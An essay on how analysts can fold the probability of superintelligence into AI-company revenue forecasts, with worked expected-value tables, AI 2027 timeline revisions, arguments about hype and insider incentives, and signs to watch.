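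The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates repeatedly. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies slipped to 2029, and Eli Lifland's to about 2032, according to FutureSearch. At the end of 2025, the group's model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

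The dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

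People who only wanted attention would be unlikely to postpone their own prediction, so the changes are some evidence of honesty. The changes also show how much these dates could move again before a 2028 revenue forecast can be checked. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

Some skeptics prematurely treated the delay as a refutation. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the original scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". According to Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 that events had effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. In July 2025, Eric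 Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made over the following year. Marcus dismissed that prediction as "pure fantasy".

### From a probability to a revenue figure

Suppose an analyst thinks an AI company will earn $200 billion in 2030 without superintelligence and $1,000 billion with it. Let p be the probability that superintelligence arrives early enough to affect that year's sales. Then:

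Expected revenue = p × revenue with superintelligence + (1 − p) × revenue without it

If p is 10%, mean revenue, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is $280 billion. Of this, $100 billion comes from the case where superintelligence arrives in time and $180 billion from the case where it doesn't. The median, which revenue is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, stays near $200 billion because there is a 90% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in time. In the table, revenue without superintelligence is assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere between $150 billion and $250 billion.

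| p | Mean | Median | Share of the mean from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 billion | $200 billion | 0% |
| 10% | $280 billion | $206 billion | 36% |
| 35% | $480 billion | $227 billion | 73% |
| 50% | $600 billion | Anywhere from $250 billion to $1,000 billion | 83% |
| 65% | $720 billion | $1,000 billion | 90% |

An analyst who used the AI Futures Project's range of 35 to 65% for p could defend any mean from $480 billion to $720 billion. The median would change even more, because it jumps as p passes 50%. When p is 50%, the mean is $600 billion, but actual revenue will almost certainly not be close to that. A company that bought enough computing power for $600 billion of sales would have far too much in one case and far too little in the other.

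A forecaster who publishes only one number hides all of this. Three analysts could each publish $280 billion for quite different reasons:

| Analyst | p | Revenue without superintelligence | Revenue with it | Change if superintelligence is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | Falls by 29% |
| Ben | 10% | $280 billion | $280 billion | None |
| Chloe | 50% | $360 billion | $200 billion | Rises by 29% |

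We can't tell whether a revenue forecast depends on superintelligence from how likely the forecaster thinks superintelligence is. Ana's forecast depends on it even though she thinks it's unlikely, while Chloe thinks it's as likely as not and her forecast doesn't depend on it.

A forecaster who rules out superintelligence also learns something about ordinary AI. Suppose Ana reached her figures by imagining three rates of progress. She gives a 20% chance that AI stalls and the company earns $100 billion, a 50% chance that progress is steady and it earns $200 billion, and a 30% chance that progress is fast. If progress is fast, there is a one-in-three chance that it leads to superintelligence and the company earns $1,000 billion. Otherwise, the company earns $300 billion. The mean is again $280 billion.

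If Ana learns that superintelligence won't arrive, fast progress becomes less likely, and her mean falls from $280 billion to $200 billion. If she instead assumes that progress is as likely to be fast as before but always stops short of superintelligence, her mean is $210 billion. So $70 billion of the $80 billion cut comes from losing sales of superintelligence, and the other $10 billion comes from fast progress being less likely. The second part would be much larger for a forecaster who thought that fast progress nearly always leads to superintelligence.

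### Why superintelligence could reduce a company's revenue

Chloe's view may seem strange, but a company that builds superintelligence might not be able to sell it at a high price, or at all. Ana's $1,000 billion could itself be an average of very different outcomes:

| After superintelligence arrives | Chance | The company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| It sells the system and has no close rival | 40% | $2,000 billion |
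| Rivals match the system and prices collapse | 30% | $500 billion |
| Governments or the company restrict sales | 20% | $250 billion |
| A government takes over, or there is a catastrophe | 10% | Nothing |

These chances are invented, and the average depends heavily on them. If restrictions were twice as likely and sales without a close rival were half as likely, the average would fall to $650 billion.

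Prices could collapse if several companies had superintelligent systems within a few months of one another. The systems might then do far more work than today's models and still bring in less money.

Restriction is a serious possibility because some of the people who expect superintelligence soonest want to stop it. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A pause before superintelligence arrives would lower p, and limits on its use afterward would lower the revenue it brings.

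Transformer also reports that senior Trump administration officials discussed buying stakes in major AI companies. A government could own shares without affecting sales, but a government that controlled a superintelligence might keep it for military or scientific use and pay the developer whatever it chose.

Forecasters also thought a global AI catastrophe would be about five times as likely if capabilities progress rapidly as if they progress slowly, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years above 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Few revenue models include a scenario in which human extinction ends revenue, but a forecaster who accepts Hubinger's estimate should include one.

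### Can anyone estimate p?

One objection is that nobody can know p. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has reached its target date yet, so we can't check anyone's accuracy, and that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data. Reasonable values of p for 2030 could easily range from 5% to more than 50%.

This is a good argument against quoting p to the nearest percentage point, but leaving p out doesn't avoid the problem. If Ana published $500 billion, she would be acting as if p were 37.5%, because the $300 billion she added to her $200 billion is 37.5% of the $800 billion gap between her two cases. She could then check whether 37.5% matches what she believes.

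If Ana thinks 5% and 35% are equally plausible values for p, she can use 20% and get the right mean forecast. Her forecast without superintelligence is $200 billion regardless of p, so reporting it separately is more useful the less certain she is about p.

### Inside knowledge and hype

People inside AI companies see models months before the public does. METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated how much its research was speeding up, so outsiders who relied on it would have been too cautious. That is a reason to give extra weight to insiders' views on what models will be able to do in the next year or so.

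Insiders know much less about customers than about their models. Altman had access to GPT-4 before almost anyone and still misjudged how quickly it would disrupt software businesses. OpenAI also failed to foresee that its sales would stall in autumn 2026.

Another objection is that insiders have a financial interest in persuading people that superintelligence is near. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype fades when a product arrives and disappoints, but AGI has no agreed definition or date, so nobody can show that it has failed to arrive, and its promoters can keep attracting money for years. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype" and argues that venture capital encourages it, since venture capitalists make money by betting on technologies that don't exist yet.

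Belsunces Gonçalves's argument fits Altman's 2019 promise to ask a future AGI how to earn a return. But it relies on statements by AI leaders and doesn't measure how much money those statements raised. It also fits the newest claims less well, because they have dates. We will know within 13 months whether AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it doesn't, and the same people keep moving the date back without losing support, that will support the argument.

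Many people who claim that superintelligence is near are also asking for things that would hurt AI companies' sales. Christiano wants the company whose foundation he helps govern to pause some of its work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving", urged the whole industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Warnings can still bring attention, donations or influence over regulation, and they can make a company's products sound powerful, but a resignation is hard to explain as an attempt to sell those products.

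A forecaster can ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030. A chief executive who needs to raise money might call it near 90% of the time if it were near and 75% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the claim from that executive should raise your estimate only to 23%. A careful forecaster might make the claim 80% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing it from them instead should raise your estimate from 20% to 50%.

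Those percentages assume that each claim brings new evidence. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Zvi were all responding to METR's report, so someone who raises p after reading METR, and again after reading each of them, counts much of the same evidence four times. Zvi worries that some people are overreacting in this way and expecting superintelligence in 2027, though he also thinks it's a mistake to give that almost no chance.

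### What to publish and what to watch

Revenue without superintelligence is the most useful figure a forecaster can publish, because readers can then apply their own probability of superintelligence. The forecaster should also give revenue with superintelligence, the probability they assign to it, and the definition and date they are using. "A 30% chance of AGI" could mean a system that does most office work in 2030 or one that outperforms every expert in 2027, and the two would affect 2028 sales very differently.

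A forecaster who borrows a probability from someone else needs to adjust it for the assumptions behind it. If the forecaster accepts a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, but thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 5%, then p is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5%, or 36.5%. The chance that superintelligence affects 2028 revenue would be lower still, because a system finished in December 2027 would take time to reach customers.

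Zvi recommends making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. For a lender, that means checking that the borrower could repay from its sales even if superintelligence doesn't arrive. A shareholder, who would share in any gains from superintelligence, can reasonably give more weight to the mean forecast.

Forecasters should also decide in advance what would change their minds:

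| Sign | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help | Raises p |
| AI largely automates more than half of AI research | Raises p |
| Progress goes from twice its old pace to four times | Raises p a great deal |
| Progress stays at twice its old pace through 2027 | Lowers p for the next few years |
| Governments agree on a long pause | Lowers p, and may lower revenue without superintelligence too |
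| Sales grow while models stay much the same | Raises revenue without superintelligence |

Sarma and colleagues suggest treating the signs about software projects and automated research as reasons to reconsider forecasts that AGI is far away. Both are better evidence than a test score because they are closer to what an AI company would need to speed up its own work. Rising sales alone should change p very little, since they can come from more companies adopting existing models.

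A forecaster should lower the probability that superintelligence will arrive by a given date as time passes without it. Suppose a forecaster starts 2027 with a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives that year, spread evenly over the months. If it hasn't arrived by July 1, the chance should fall to 33%, and if it hasn't arrived by October 1, to 20%. A forecaster who expects it late in the year should lower the estimate more slowly, but should write down the schedule in January.
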